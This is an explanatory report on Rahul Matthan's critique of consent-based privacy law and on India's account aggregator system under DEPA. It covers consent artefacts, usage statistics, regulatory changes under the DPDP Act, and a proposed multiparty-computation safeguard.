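# Rahul Matthan on India's Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture and account aggregators

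## Why does Matthan say that consent fails to protect people?

The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) is India's legal and technical design for sharing personal data at the person's direction. For example, someone who wants a loan can tell their bank to send their account records to a lender. The first working form of DEPA is the account aggregator framework, in which companies licensed by the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, carry the request and the encrypted records between the two institutions, but only after the person consents. Rahul Matthan, an Indian technology lawyer, has long promoted this system, but before that he wrote a detailed attack on consent as a way of protecting privacy.

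Matthan co-founded the law firm Trilegal in 2000 and leads its technology practice. He has written a weekly column, Ex Machina, for the newspaper Mint since 2016, and his books include *Privacy 3.0* and *The Third Way*. According to a conference biography, CBR-IISc's *Rahul Matthan*, he advised the Finance Ministry on digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and data) during India's G20 presidency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Rahul Matthan* page also lists government committees, including the Reserve Bank's committee on responsible AI and the one that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. NITI Aayog's *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), a discussion draft from the government's policy think tank, set out the design of DEPA. Its acknowledgements list Matthan among the people who made the rollout possible, though not among those who prepared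 the paper. In *Give the account aggregator system a privacy upgrade*, Matthan (2024) says he has worked on several versions of India's digital public infrastructure, so he writes his columns on the subject as a participant.

### The rules he inherited

In a 2025 Ex Machina column, Matthan traces the handful of rules that data protection laws share to a 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) wrote it when large organisations were moving their files on people onto computers. The report proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice, and the rules that grew out of it are called the Fair Information Practice Principles. India's present law calls the person whom the data is about the "data principal", and the organisation that decides why and how to process it the "data fiduciary". Matthan's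 2017 paper calls them the "data subject" and the "data controller".

| Principle | What it asks of an organisation today | Nearest rule in the 1973 report |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell people what data it collects and how it will use the data | Publish a yearly notice describing each record system |
| Consent | Get the person's agreement before processing the data | Get consent for uses outside the system's stated purposes |
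| Purpose specification | State in advance what the data is for | Give the system's purposes in the yearly notice |
| Use limitation | Use the data only for the purpose for which the person shared it | Let people prevent use for other purposes |
| Data minimisation | Collect no more than the purpose needs | Keep to a minimum any extra identifiable data for statistics and research |
| Retention limits | Delete the data once it has served its purpose | Remove data from computer files when it is no longer timely |

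Today's consent model descends less directly from the committee's work than Matthan's column suggests. The committee's five basic principles ban secret record systems and deal with access, use for other purposes, correction and reliability, but not minimisation. The committee also did not make consent a general condition of collecting data. An organisation needed consent chiefly to use data in a new way or pass it to a system outside the code. The model Matthan attacks, in which one click at sign-up covers everything in a privacy policy, looks more like American practice of the late 1990s. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), by McDonald and Cranor, describes how the US Federal Trade Commission then left companies to publish their own policies and expected consumers to read them and choose.

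### Three objections to consent

In the summer of 2017, India had no general data protection statute and was about to draft one. In *Beyond Consent* (2017), a discussion paper for the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, Matthan urged the drafters not to base it on consent. He argues that once a person has agreed, the organisation may use the data for the purpose it named without being liable for the consequences. Consent therefore protects people only if they can judge what they are agreeing to, and Matthan gives three reasons to think that they cannot.

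Matthan starts with consent fatigue. People sign dense standard contracts so often that they stop reading them. He cites McDonald and Cranor's estimate that reading every privacy policy would have cost Americans more than $781 billion a year in lost time. They looked at the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. That comes to 244 hours of reading per person, or about 54 billion hours for 221 million users. They valued an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage and an hour at work at twice the average wage.

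The $781 billion figure is a middle estimate in a range from about $560 billion to $1.1 trillion, so Matthan's "exceeded" slightly overstates it. The total also depends heavily on how the time is priced. Reading at work accounts for $617 billion of it, though it covers only about a third of the sites. The estimate of time spent reading is more reliable. It comes to 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

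Refusing consent is often impractical. In a 2017 interview with the business publication Founding Fuel (*Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability*), Matthan gave the example of WhatsApp. People who decline to use it cut themselves off from friends who talk only there.

Matthan also argues that consent would fail to protect people even if they read every policy. Modern databases exchange data through standard software connections, and companies write consent to these exchanges into their policies. In the interview, he gives the example of combining fitness tracker records with data on food, purchases and location. A person may have agreed to each collection and even to the sharing, but could not have learned from the policies what the combined data would reveal, because nobody knows that until someone links the data.

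A consent rule that applies only to personal data does not protect people from machine learning, which can profile them using data collected without their consent. Indian law at the time did not require consent for collecting non-personal data. Algorithms can find patterns in harmless fragments of such data and assemble an accurate profile of a particular person, including sensitive facts that the person never disclosed to anyone.

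Shorter and clearer forms would ease fatigue, but they would not prevent harm from unforeseen combinations of data or from data that can be obtained without asking. Matthan's case for a different kind of law therefore rests mostly on linked databases and machine learning, and only a little on the reading-time estimate. He also wrote that if people cannot give informed consent, limiting companies to the uses that people consented to is "meaningless". This conclusion about use limitation matters for what he did later.

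A Carnegie Endowment (2020) paper on a later Indian data protection bill also concluded that strengthening consent was unlikely to protect personal data.

### Liability in place of permission

*Beyond Consent* would let organisations collect and process data without asking for consent first, but would hold them responsible for the harm they cause. Matthan calls this accountability and adds two other principles, autonomy and security. Autonomy would let people restrict what an organisation does with their data, and security would make careless storage punishable by a fine or prison even if it harmed nobody.

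A statute would give everyone four rights. The right to fair treatment means decisions without bias. The right to information covers what data an organisation holds about a person, what it has done with the data and who has seen it. People would also have a right to the security of their data, and a right against processing, which would let them tell an organisation to stop processing it. Matthan imagined a dashboard for this last right, where people could switch off particular uses and see what they would lose. Someone who turned off location tracking, for example, would lose turn-by-turn directions.

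People could not waive these rights. The rights would apply against anyone who handles their data, including the state, whether or not they had a contract with that handler. Companies could still ask for consent, as other countries require them to, but could not use it as a defence.

Matthan said the law should recognise four harms: financial loss, damage to reputation, discrimination, and manipulation of choice, where a company uses a person's past data to narrow what they see or can buy. An organisation that caused such harm would have to restore the person to their earlier position or, if it couldn't, pay compensation. If several organisations had handled the data and nobody could apportion the blame, each would be liable for all of the harm. Damages could reach 5% of global turnover. Matthan took that figure from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but the ceiling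 there is 4%.

Matthan's main example is a bank whose machine learning system picks up a pattern in past data and therefore rejects loan applicants from "backward castes", an Indian term for castes with a history of disadvantage. One of those applicants has good credit. This person has little ground for complaint under the consent model, because they signed a form that let the bank use their data to assess a loan, and the bank did so. Matthan's model holds that the bank has breached the right to fair treatment even though the applicant consented. The bank must correct the algorithm, notify the people it may have affected and repair the applicant's record.

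But the applicant has to find out, and all they see is a refusal. Matthan therefore proposed "learned intermediaries", certified auditors with the technical training to detect bias, who would review organisations' algorithms periodically. They would work in three stages:

1. **Query review.** Organisations would have to publish the queries they run on databases about people. A query about the caste of loan applicants has no bearing on a loan and would stand out.
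2. **Black box audit.** The auditor leaves the algorithm closed and compares what goes in with what comes out.
3. **Algorithm review.** If the results look harmful, the auditor can demand access to the algorithm itself.

The auditors would suggest fixes, such as adding random noise to break up a biased pattern. A Data Commissioner would investigate complaints and order redress.

The query review would detect a lending system that directly queries applicants' caste. But a system can still reproduce caste distinctions through surnames or postcodes, and its published queries would not reveal this. That leaves the black box audit, but to check whether refusals fall more heavily on some castes than others, the auditor needs to know, or guess, the applicants' caste.

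### What the critics asked, and what Matthan answered

On 4 September 2017 Matthan chaired a roundtable on the paper with researchers, technologists, investors and civil society groups. Venkataraman and Patri (2017), who had both edited *Beyond Consent*, recorded the objections in *Charting a New Framework for Data Protection in India*, but no replies. This report therefore takes Matthan's answers from the August interview, an online discussion on 1 September in Founding Fuel's *The future of privacy*, and his later submissions to the authorities.

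One objection was paternalism. A person may trust a company and knowingly accept a risk, and a law that overrides this choice lets the state claim to know best. Matthan had already said in the online discussion that few people make an informed decision. He would replace consent with accountability for everyone except children, and he thought that a right to stop the use of data afterwards could serve autonomy as well as a right to refuse beforehand. A right to stop works tolerably for data that a company goes on using, but badly for a disclosure that does its damage once, because stopping further use does not undo what an employer has already learned. Matthan also granted in the interview that people often cannot tell who holds a profile of them, and so would not know whom to stop.

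Proving harm is harder. *Beyond Consent* makes organisations liable for "provable harm" but leaves open whether a company that identifies someone by combining data sets has already done harm, or whether the person must wait for something worse. Participants also asked how anyone would find the culprit among the many holders of the same data. Matthan's answer was to make every holder liable for the whole harm. The injured person could then pursue the richest company in the chain, and every company would have a reason to anonymise data properly before passing it on.

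In their October submission to the telecom regulator, *Privacy, Security and Ownership of Data in the Telecom Sector*, Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2017) accepted that people usually cannot trace what harmed them, and wanted auditors for that reason. They also put the burden on the data fiduciary to show that it had taken due care, but a fiduciary that showed this would not be liable. This is a real retreat from Matthan's position in August, when he said that he would hold a company responsible for a gender-biased result even if it never intended one. Under the October version, a bank that tested its lending system conscientiously and still missed the caste pattern might owe the applicant nothing.

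Matthan himself raised the most damaging objection. *Beyond Consent* notes, in a closing list of unfinished work, that a biased pattern can lie hidden for years while it affects large numbers of people, and that audits of algorithms come after the damage. Matthan asks how anyone would remedy this but does not answer. The telecom submission asserts that audits can prevent harm as well as correct it. Regular checks would shorten the time that a bad pattern runs unnoticed, but they would not help the people it harmed before the first check. The roundtable record also gives reason to doubt audits. According to it, India already had information security audits, mainly through the government agency CERT-In, and these often added cost and complexity while doing little for security.

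When asked in the interview whether India had the institutions to enforce such a law, Matthan said the country would have to create them. He also said that small firms would probably have to bear the cost, since some of the worst leaks would come from them. His own paper is more lenient and would exempt most start-ups from a compulsory audit.

By February 2018 Matthan's position had shifted again. In *A Data Protection Framework for India*, Matthan, Venkataraman and Patri (2018) wrote to the committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna that was preparing the new law, and called their model "ConsentPlus". The roundtable had suggested a similar model, in which consent would govern except where one could reasonably infer that the person had not agreed to the harm. ConsentPlus gave accountability at least as much weight as consent and treated data differently depending on how it was collected. It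 would keep notice and consent for data people provide when they sign up to a service, but rely on accountability for data the service or a sensor collects afterwards, when asking for consent is impractical.

It is easier to imagine ConsentPlus in a statute than a system without consent, but it would give people less access to their data. *Beyond Consent* had proposed giving people access to all the data about them. Under ConsentPlus, they would have no right to see or correct the data that a service collects as they use it, and would depend almost entirely on the auditors. The committee reported in July 2018 and, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, treated the relationship between a person and a service provider as a fiduciary one. Matthan had written of a fiduciary responsibility a year earlier, but the committee did not necessarily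 get the idea from him.

### The critic who backed a consent system

These views make Matthan an unlikely supporter of DEPA. NITI Aayog based the design on the premise that individuals are the best judges of how their data should be used, which is nearly the opposite of what *Beyond Consent* argues. NITI Aayog's draft accepts that consent cannot be the only safeguard, but DEPA still relies on people who do not read privacy policies to agree in advance to a stated purpose.

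In the August 2017 interview with Founding Fuel, Matthan supported the consent tools then being built for IndiaStack, India's set of public digital systems for identity, payments and data, because they would let a person switch the use of data on and off in fine detail. He had criticised companies for using consent as an excuse, whereas these tools would give the person control. But he added the condition that people should first know what an organisation is doing with their data and what harm could follow. *Beyond Consent* had argued in its opening pages that people mostly cannot know this.

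## How does an account aggregator share data, and why does Matthan support it?

In a 2022 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment, five years after *Beyond Consent*, Matthan and his Trilegal colleague Ramann address a different weakness in privacy laws, which give people rights over their data but often no practical way to use them. Their example is a person who needs to show a lender that they can repay a loan. Banks and other institutions already hold the evidence, but the applicant has to collect printouts from each of them, have the papers notarised and hand them in. Digitising the records does not solve this by itself, because institutions store data in different formats.

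The quicker workarounds are riskier. NITI Aayog lists "screen scraping", in which people give a company their bank username and password so that it can log in and copy the data. This gives the company access to the whole account, even if it needs only some of the data. DEPA replaces both the printouts and the passwords with a request that the person can approve or refuse, and a separate company handles that request.

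### From request to transfer

Account aggregators date from 2 September 2016, when the Reserve Bank of India issued its *Master Direction- Non-Banking Financial Company* (2016). New directions from the Reserve Bank of India (2025) replaced it on 28 November 2025. The change seems to have been mostly administrative, since the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI invites public comments* (2025), which accompanied the draft, described it as a consolidation of existing instructions on an "as-is" basis.

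Take an invented example. Asha wants a loan, and the lender wants to see six months of statements from her two banks. Combining Matthan and Ramann's description with the 2025 directions gives this sequence:

1. Asha enrols with an account aggregator and tells it which banks she uses. The aggregator links to her accounts without asking for her banking passwords, which the directions forbid it to request or store.
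2. She applies for the loan. The lender, as data user, sends the aggregator a request that sets out what it wants and why.
3. The aggregator shows the request to Asha, usually in an app, and tells her that she can complain to the authorities if it does not resolve a grievance.
4. Asha approves. If she refuses, nothing moves.
5. The aggregator sends a signed instruction to both banks, which are the data providers.
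6. Each bank checks that the consent is valid, that the dates and use match, and that the aggregator is genuine. It then signs the statements digitally and sends them in encrypted form.
7. The aggregator verifies the lender's identity and passes on the statements, which the lender decrypts.

The banks must respond in real time. Their digital signatures replace the notary, because the lender can use them to check that nobody altered the statements on the way.

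The directions allow only firms that a financial regulator has registered and supervises to be data users, so a landlord or an employer could not send Asha a request through this system. A lender regulated by the Reserve Bank that joins to receive data must also join as a provider if it holds data of the listed kinds. This stops a large bank from collecting its rivals' records without sharing its own.

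The instruction in step 5 takes the form of a consent artefact, a standard record that computers can read. The directions specify its contents, shown here with invented entries for Asha's loan:

| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Customer's identity, with optional contact details | Asha's name and mobile number |
| Nature of the information | Savings account statements from two banks, June to November 2026 |
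| Purpose | Assessing a loan application |
| Recipient | The lender |
| Address for notifications | A web address that receives a message each time someone uses the artefact to get data |
| Dates and signature | Created 5 December 2026, expires 12 December 2026, with the aggregator's identity and digital signature |
| Anything else the Reserve Bank prescribes | None in this example |

Matthan and Ramann also include how long the lender will keep the data, which the directions do not list. The directions require an expiry date for the consent, but that date only ends the lender's permission to fetch statements and does not set when the lender must delete them. The Reserve Bank can prescribe further fields, so a retention period may well appear in practice.

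### Who can see what

The aggregator knows that a particular lender has asked for Asha's statements and which banks hold them, but it cannot read the statements. NITI Aayog calls this being "data blind" and explains that only the intended data user can process the encrypted data. The aggregator's record of which lenders a person has approached could still suggest financial trouble, so the directions bar aggregators from using customer information for anything except the service the customer requested.

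An aggregator's inability to read the data it carries comes more from the technical design than from the wording of the Reserve Bank's directions. In the directions, the bank forbids an aggregator to keep the financial data that passes through it, but does not say that the aggregator must be unable to read the data. The bank does expect the institutions it regulates to follow technical specifications published by its information technology subsidiary.

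Asha should assume that her banks can find out where she is applying for credit, because the directions require the artefact that a bank receives to name the recipient. *The design of a data governance system*, a paper by Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues (2022) for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, says instead that data providers and data users do not know each other's identity. It is also hard to believe that users do not know who the provider is, since a lender gains little from the signature on a bank statement unless it knows which bank signed.

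Matthan and Ramann also call the arrangement "double-blind", but for narrower reasons. The lender does not deal with the banks directly, and the intermediary cannot read the data it carries. Both are true in Asha's case.

### Six properties and five principles

The consent artefact follows six design properties, which the Indian documents abbreviate to ORGANS: open, revocable, granular, auditable, notice and secure.

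"Open" means that every institution uses the same published standard, so a lender connected to the system can receive data from any bank in it without negotiating a separate link to each. This also keeps the price down. Tiwari and colleagues found one technology supplier that charged data users ₹100,000 to connect and then ₹5, or about seven US cents, for each retrieval.

Asha can revoke her consent for both banks or for only one. The aggregator must then send a fresh artefact to the provider. Tiwari and colleagues take revocation to include deletion of the data, but the directions refer only to revoking consent to *obtain* information. They do not require a lender to return statements it already has.

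The request is granular because it specifies particular data for a particular use. NITI Aayog wanted each kind of data to have its own time limit and its own sharing permissions. For auditing, the system logs each consent, and the aggregator must let customers see what they agreed to and who received their data. For notice, NITI Aayog wanted people to get a message by email, text or app whenever someone creates or revokes a consent and whenever a party requests, sends or refuses data. The system secures data with encryption and with signatures that reveal tampering.

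Matthan and Ramann then match DEPA to the principles in most privacy laws. Several of these principles go back to the 1973 American report. The right-hand column below adds the basis for each claim.

| Principle | What Matthan and Ramann say DEPA does | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and consent | Puts the notice inside each request and collects consent for each transfer | The aggregator may not move data without consent |
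| Purpose limitation | Makes the data user state its purpose before it gets the data | A rule that the user must keep to the artefact |
| Data minimisation | Allows a narrow purpose, because the user states it close to the time of transfer | The user's choice of what to request, and the person's willingness to refuse |
| Retention limitation | States how long the user will keep the data, after which it must return or destroy it | The user's compliance |
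| Integrity and confidentiality | Encrypts the data from end to end | The encryption itself |

The technology enforces consent and confidentiality during the transfer. For purpose and retention, it provides a clear written record of what the lender promised, which would help a regulator prove a breach but does not prevent one. Data minimisation falls somewhere between the two. Tiwari and colleagues describe templates from which the data user picks a request suited to its purpose, and they argue that nobody would request too much data because sorting through it would be too expensive. This safeguard is weak because it fails once processing becomes cheap. NITI Aayog was more cautious in 2020 and listed minimal request templates among the tools the industry still had to build.

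Tiwari and colleagues recommend this kind of system to other countries. They set out a template of desirable features and find that India's financial system meets all of them except that it does not yet work across other sectors. The assessment is not independent, because two of the four authors came from iSPIRT, a volunteer technology group whose team prepared the NITI Aayog draft, and the template takes its ORGANS properties from that draft. Tiwari and colleagues also thank Matthan for "close collaboration" that has "imprinted" the paper, and Ramann for her support. Their views are not necessarily those of the Bank for International Settlements. The paper does establish that the people around DEPA, including Matthan, shared a worked-out account of it by 2022.

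### How a critic of consent came to support it

*Beyond Consent* criticized the use of a single agreement to cover everything in a privacy policy. Asha instead agrees to share named records with one recipient for one purpose, at the time she wants the loan. Matthan and Ramann write that collecting consent for each transfer lets people give "more meaningful consent than is otherwise possible".

One approval can cover more than one transfer. Tiwari and colleagues allow for recurring consent, and the artefact includes a notification address so that every use of it can be reported. A lender could ask to check Asha's account each month until the loan ends. Her consent would still be far more specific than consent to a privacy policy, but in December she would be agreeing to disclosures the following June without knowing what her statements would show.

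Matthan already supported such tools in 2017, when he welcomed IndiaStack's consent tools. The aggregator's list of consents, with a way to revoke each one, looks like a partial version of the dashboard he imagined in *Beyond Consent*. This comparison is an inference, as Matthan does not make it in the Carnegie chapter.

Matthan gives his most direct explanation in *Consent Managers*, a column from early 2025. He says that DEPA provides data portability, the ability to have data held by one organisation moved to another. Although DEPA uses a consent artefact, he has long opposed describing it as a consent management framework, a label that he says "minimizes all that it stands for".

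This distinction partly resolves the puzzle, although what follows is again an inference. The consent that Matthan attacked in 2017 let a company use a person's data and escape liability for the consequences. Asha's consent works more like a payment instruction. She wants the banks to share her records because she expects to get something in return, and without the system the banks would not share them. Someone can think that people are bad at judging privacy policies and still think that they should be able to give such an instruction.

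But Asha's approval both instructs her banks to share her statements and permits the lender to use them. The portability argument covers only the instruction. Once the lender has the statements, the 2017 objections apply again. Asha may need the loan too badly to refuse, and she cannot tell from the request what the lender might learn by combining six months of spending with other data about her. Even consent fatigue could return, because shorter requests may come more often.

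The difficulty is clearest in Matthan's treatment of use limitation. In 2017 he called it meaningless without informed consent, but in 2022 he and Ramann counted purpose limitation among DEPA's strengths. These positions are consistent only if people who read a short request at the time of a transfer understand it well enough to give informed consent, while people who accept a privacy policy do not. That is plausible for a request such as "six months of statements, to assess a loan", but less so for the inferences a lender might draw from those statements. Neither the Carnegie chapter nor the 2025 column addresses the 2017 objections.

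NITI Aayog's draft is closer to Matthan's earlier views than its premise about individual choice would suggest. It warns that "consent alone cannot be the only backstop", and one of its guiding principles is that a person's consent does not absolve institutions of responsibility for the data. *Beyond Consent* had likewise argued that companies should not be able to use consent as a defence. Under the draft, a future data protection authority would penalise misuse, alongside existing regulators such as the Reserve Bank. The draft also suggests deliberate pauses before people share data, and cooling-off periods for especially sensitive data. Matthan may have influenced these passages, but the acknowledgements do not show it.

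The draft also argues that the organisations holding people's data have very different interests in its use from the people themselves. DEPA therefore assigns the handling of consent to a separate company whose interests should be closer to the customer's. Yet the draft expects that aggregators may charge the institutions that use the data rather than customers, who are used to free services. An aggregator that depends on lenders for its income has some reason to make it easy for customers to consent.

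### Consent managers under the DPDP Act

Matthan dislikes the term "consent manager", but it is now part of Indian law. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva explains that under the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act of 2023, a consent manager is a single point of contact through which a person can give, manage, review and withdraw consent. It must register with the Data Protection Board, the regulator created by the Act.

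Many companies took this to mean the services that record visitors' cookie choices for websites in Europe. Matthan believes the government wanted to give DEPA a basis in statute and borrowed the loose description of it, without realising the words meant something else in data protection.

He thought the draft rules of January 2025 had cleared up the confusion. One of their illustrations involved a bank, a new lender and a customer in Asha's position. In another, a consent manager arranged access to records in a person's digital locker. The draft also required that consent managers be unable to read the data they helped share. Matthan concluded from the draft that the government would register only "entities like account aggregators", and that consent managers would offer the same portability service as account aggregators in every sector that adopts DEPA. He and Ramann had earlier given the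 example of a hospital sending a patient's records to a health insurer.

The government notified the final rules on 13 November 2025. They kept the consent manager as a registered intermediary under Rule 4. According to Bisani in *India's Consent Manager Framework*, that rule was to take effect after one year, and most of the other operational rules after eighteen months.

IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that the framework took effect on schedule and that the government launched a portal for companies applying to register as consent managers. Applicants must be Indian companies with the technical and operational capacity and a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees). The Board has to assess the applications, but it had nobody to do so. An official told the Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026)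 that the government had not finalised the appointments as of 14 November 2026. Even a registered company would have to wait for customers, because the provisions that let people act through a consent manager start only in May 2027, according to Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026).

The ministry's announcement describes a platform for giving, managing, reviewing and withdrawing consent. It does not mention moving data, so the public description is still the one Matthan objects to.

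The Reserve Bank's rules are also an obstacle to his expectation about who would register. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) points to the overlap between the roles of account aggregator and consent manager, and to the different qualifications for each. Account aggregators have the most relevant experience, but the 2025 directions forbid them from doing any other business. On a plain reading, an aggregator that wanted to carry hospital records as a consent manager would need an exemption from the Reserve Bank, or its owners would have to form a separate company.

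## How much control do people gain in practice?

The number of consents given through account aggregators grew from about 0.93 million in early August 2022 (Panda, *All 12 public sector banks go live on account aggregator network*) to nearly 125 million by November 2024 (Matthan, *Tech Solutions for Use Limitation*). It had passed 500 million by 2 September 2026, according to *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026) by Sahamati, the industry body for the system. Sahamati also reports that lenders used the system for 36.8 million loans in the year to March 2026, or 11.8% of all retail and small-business loans.

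### What a count of consents can show

Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2025), a presentation for lenders, explains that a consent counts as fulfilled once the data has reached the institution that asked for it. The 500 million figure therefore counts completed deliveries, not people, and it would be the same whether customers had studied each request or approved it without reading it. One approval can also allow many retrievals of data. Sahamati's September figures include more than six billion retrievals, about twelve for each fulfilled consent.

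Refusals would be better evidence of choice. By June 2026 institutions had raised more than 1,972 million requests, according to Sahamati's newsletter *Varta* (2026). Of these, 493 million ended in a delivery and about three in four did not. Some of those customers presumably said no, but the newsletter does not separate them from customers who gave up or ran into a fault. The 2025 presentation lists many possible faults. A customer's bank may not be connected, the customer may enter the wrong one-time password, and a request covering several banks fails if one of them does not deliver. Lenders can also raise a new request as soon as a bank rejects one, so a single loan application may produce several requests. Neither the newsletter nor the September announcement gives a number for revocations.

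Lenders have shown one sign of restraint. When the total stood at about 390 million consents, Sahamati reported that monthly data retrievals had fallen by 22.5% while consents kept growing. It credited its Fair Use standards, which limit how much data institutions request and how often. The decline is good news for customers, but it is little evidence of what they chose to allow, because it reflects institutions' decisions about what to fetch.

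There is little evidence on how well people understand what they consent to. *Open Finance Revisited*, by Kondi, Kanwar and colleagues, cites a survey in which about 80% of customers believed they understood the terms on which they shared financial data. They were less clear about how to revoke consent and how often an institution could fetch their data, two things that are supposed to set this system apart from a privacy policy. The survey came from Silence Laboratories, which employs most of the paper's contributors and sells a technical remedy, so it had an interest in finding a problem.

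A similar complaint then came from inside the system. On 10 December 2025, PTI reported that Ashwini Kumar Tewari, managing director of State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, was worried about customers giving "a single consent for everything", from loans to wealth management, without reading the fine print. He urged the industry to build safeguards before the authorities imposed a ban.

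In principle this should not happen, because every consent artefact has to state a purpose. Perhaps lenders write very broad purposes, or perhaps Tewari meant the terms that customers accept when they join an aggregator. PTI's report does not make clear which. Two days later, in its *Official Statement on the Account Aggregator Consent Mechanism* (2025), Sahamati welcomed the remarks, pointed to its Fair Use Guidelines and code of conduct, and promised to discuss "additional guardrails" with its members. It did not dispute that customers sign without reading. Matthan had made the same complaint about privacy policies in 2017.

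### What happens once the lender has the data

Matthan's November 2024 column presents the account aggregator system as proof that engineers can build data protection principles into infrastructure. He concedes "one important shortcoming", which is that nothing technical stops the institution that receives the data from using it for another purpose.

Critics had pointed this out three years earlier. For *Tech Tools to Facilitate and Manage Consent*, a 2021 study for the Internet Democracy Project, Jain interviewed people who had designed, run or criticised the system, including Matthan. The Reserve Bank's directions already prohibited lenders from using data outside the stated purpose, but Jain found no technical or regulatory way to check whether they complied. The directions required data providers to log requests, but did not require data users to log what they did with the data or whom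 they passed it to.

Matthan's column counts retention limits among the principles that the artefact builds in and treats use limitation as the only exception. The claim about retention is hard to accept, though this is an inference from an issue Matthan does not discuss. Retention limits, like use limitation, depend on the lender's compliance, because no part of the system can delete Asha's decrypted statements or detect a copy. Prakash (2026), in *LFDT Summit 2026*, a blog post for Silence Laboratories, agrees that no cryptographic constraint stops a lender from keeping data beyond the agreed period.

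*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the system the world's most developed example of "governing retrieval rather than storage". The phrase is meant as praise, since the aggregator may fetch and forward data but never store it. It also describes the limit of Asha's control fairly well, because the lender stores the data it receives.

Data minimisation has a similar weakness at the other end of the transfer. Saurabh Punjwani, one of the system's architects, acknowledged to Jain that the system had no good way to stop data users and consent managers from colluding to collect too much data.

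### Computing on data that nobody can read

The column also recommends a repair from "a recent paper", which is very probably *Open Finance Revisited*, because Kondi and colleagues use the same unusual names for the parts. One of the five contributors came from Sahamati. Their idea is that the lender should never receive the statements at all, only the answers it needs. For Asha's loan it would work like this:

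1. Three separately run computers, or nodes, jointly create an encryption key for the bank to use. Each node has only a share of the matching key that decrypts the data.
2. The bank encrypts Asha's statements and sends them as it does now. The nodes decrypt them together, in such a way that each node obtains a share of the data and none sees a readable statement.
3. The lender writes the calculation it wants using a fixed set of commands. A "consent prover" checks the commands against what Asha agreed to.
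4. The nodes run the calculation on their shares and release only the result.

An invented example shows how step 4 works. Suppose Asha earned ₹40,000 in October and ₹35,000 in November, and agreed that the lender could learn the total. Working in thousands, the system splits 40 and 35 into three random numbers each. Each set of three adds up to the original figure if we ignore the hundreds digit of the sum.

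| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 | Piece 3 | Sum | Ignoring hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 17 | 58 | 65 | 140 | 40 |
| November | 82 | 9 | 44 | 135 | 35 |
| Both months | 99 | 67 | 9 | 175 | 75 |

Node A stores pieces 1 and 2 of each figure, node B stores pieces 2 and 3, and node C stores pieces 3 and 1. For October, node A holds 17 and 58. The missing piece could be any number from 0 to 99, so these two reveal nothing about Asha's income. To find the total, each node adds its October pieces to its November pieces. (In the third column, 65 and 44 make 109, which becomes 9.) The nodes then pool the bottom row and get 75, or ₹75,000, without anyone seeing either month's income.

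Multiplication takes more work. The product of two split numbers contains nine products of pieces. Each node stores two pieces of each number, so the nodes can compute all nine between them, three each. But they have to exchange messages to combine the results, and a dishonest node could send a false message. In the simplified version that Kondi and colleagues set out, the nodes test each multiplication against random trial calculations. After 80 tests, a false result has at most a 1 in 2<sup>80</sup> chance of passing. The real design applies the same principle to single bits instead of thousands of rupees.

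The mathematics protects Asha only if the nodes do not collude. Nodes A and B together have all three pieces and can rebuild everything. The paper suggests that the lender, the aggregator and Sahamati could each run a node. The lender would then need only one other operator to collude with it, and the aggregator may depend on lenders for its fees. Matthan recognizes this risk and asks for operators with different incentives. *Deploying MPC in Open Finance*, a 2025 talk by Kondi, Bhimrajka and colleagues, describes a better arrangement, in which the nodes belong to the lender, the bank or its proxy, and an infrastructure provider. A bank that runs its own node learns nothing new, since it already has the statements.

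Vague purposes are a harder problem. The consent prover can check whether a command is on the approved list, but someone has to decide which commands belong under "assessing a loan". The paper's example is a query that counts a customer's purchases from one merchant and gives their average value. A lender that could run this seemingly harmless query for every merchant would learn much of the spending profile that the system was meant to hide. Kondi and colleagues would have auditors examine what the commands reveal, which again means relying on experts, as in *Beyond Consent*. Asha would have to trust them because she can hardly judge the commands herself.

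The design also does not control the result once the lender has it. The lender receives Asha's income or credit score in readable form and can store it, combine it with other data or use it to sell her something else. Matthan writes that the repair would give India "a complete technological solution" covering all the key privacy principles. It would protect the raw statements much better than the present system does, but Asha would still have to trust the lender's promises about how it uses the result and how long it keeps it.

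It is also slow. The 2025 talk reports that processing a small bank statement took minutes. Much of that time went to reading the file without revealing its contents. For example, the amount 104.3 takes up one more character than 54.2, so the position of the next field reveals something about the number, and the nodes have to pad every entry to hide its length. The team was running a pilot with the finance app Fold, on infrastructure from Sahamati. By comparison, the existing system handles about 295 million retrievals a month. Lenders would bear extra cost and delay to receive less data, so they are unlikely to adopt the design widely unless a regulator makes them. In March 2026 Prakash still described the gap as open.

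### The critics' case and the replies to it

Better cryptography would not help a borrower who has no real choice about sharing data. In *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture*, a paper for the research group IT for Change, Mahindru and Mittal (2021) warned that lenders might ask for more data than they need and turn away anyone who refused, as phone apps do with permissions. They also expected the system to become compulsory in practice, as India's electronic toll tags had.

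Founders and engineers at three aggregators told Jain that customers could refuse without penalty because they had many other ways to get credit. That still seems broadly right, since most retail and small-business loans do not go through the system. But in its 2025 presentation, Sahamati advises lenders to make account aggregators the default way to collect data and to pay sales teams incentives for adoption. A borrower who turns down the aggregator will probably still have to hand over the same statements another way, so the choice is mostly about how to share the data. This matters because lenders accounted for about 65% of successful consents in the year to March 2025.

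Most of the people Jain interviewed agreed that data users write the consent requests. For loans, the terms would probably be fixed in advance and sometimes preselected. Jain notes that customers cannot see the actual data before the bank sends it, so they cannot catch an error that might cost them the loan. Lenders could all settle on the same excessive terms, for example by asking to store data when viewing it would be enough.

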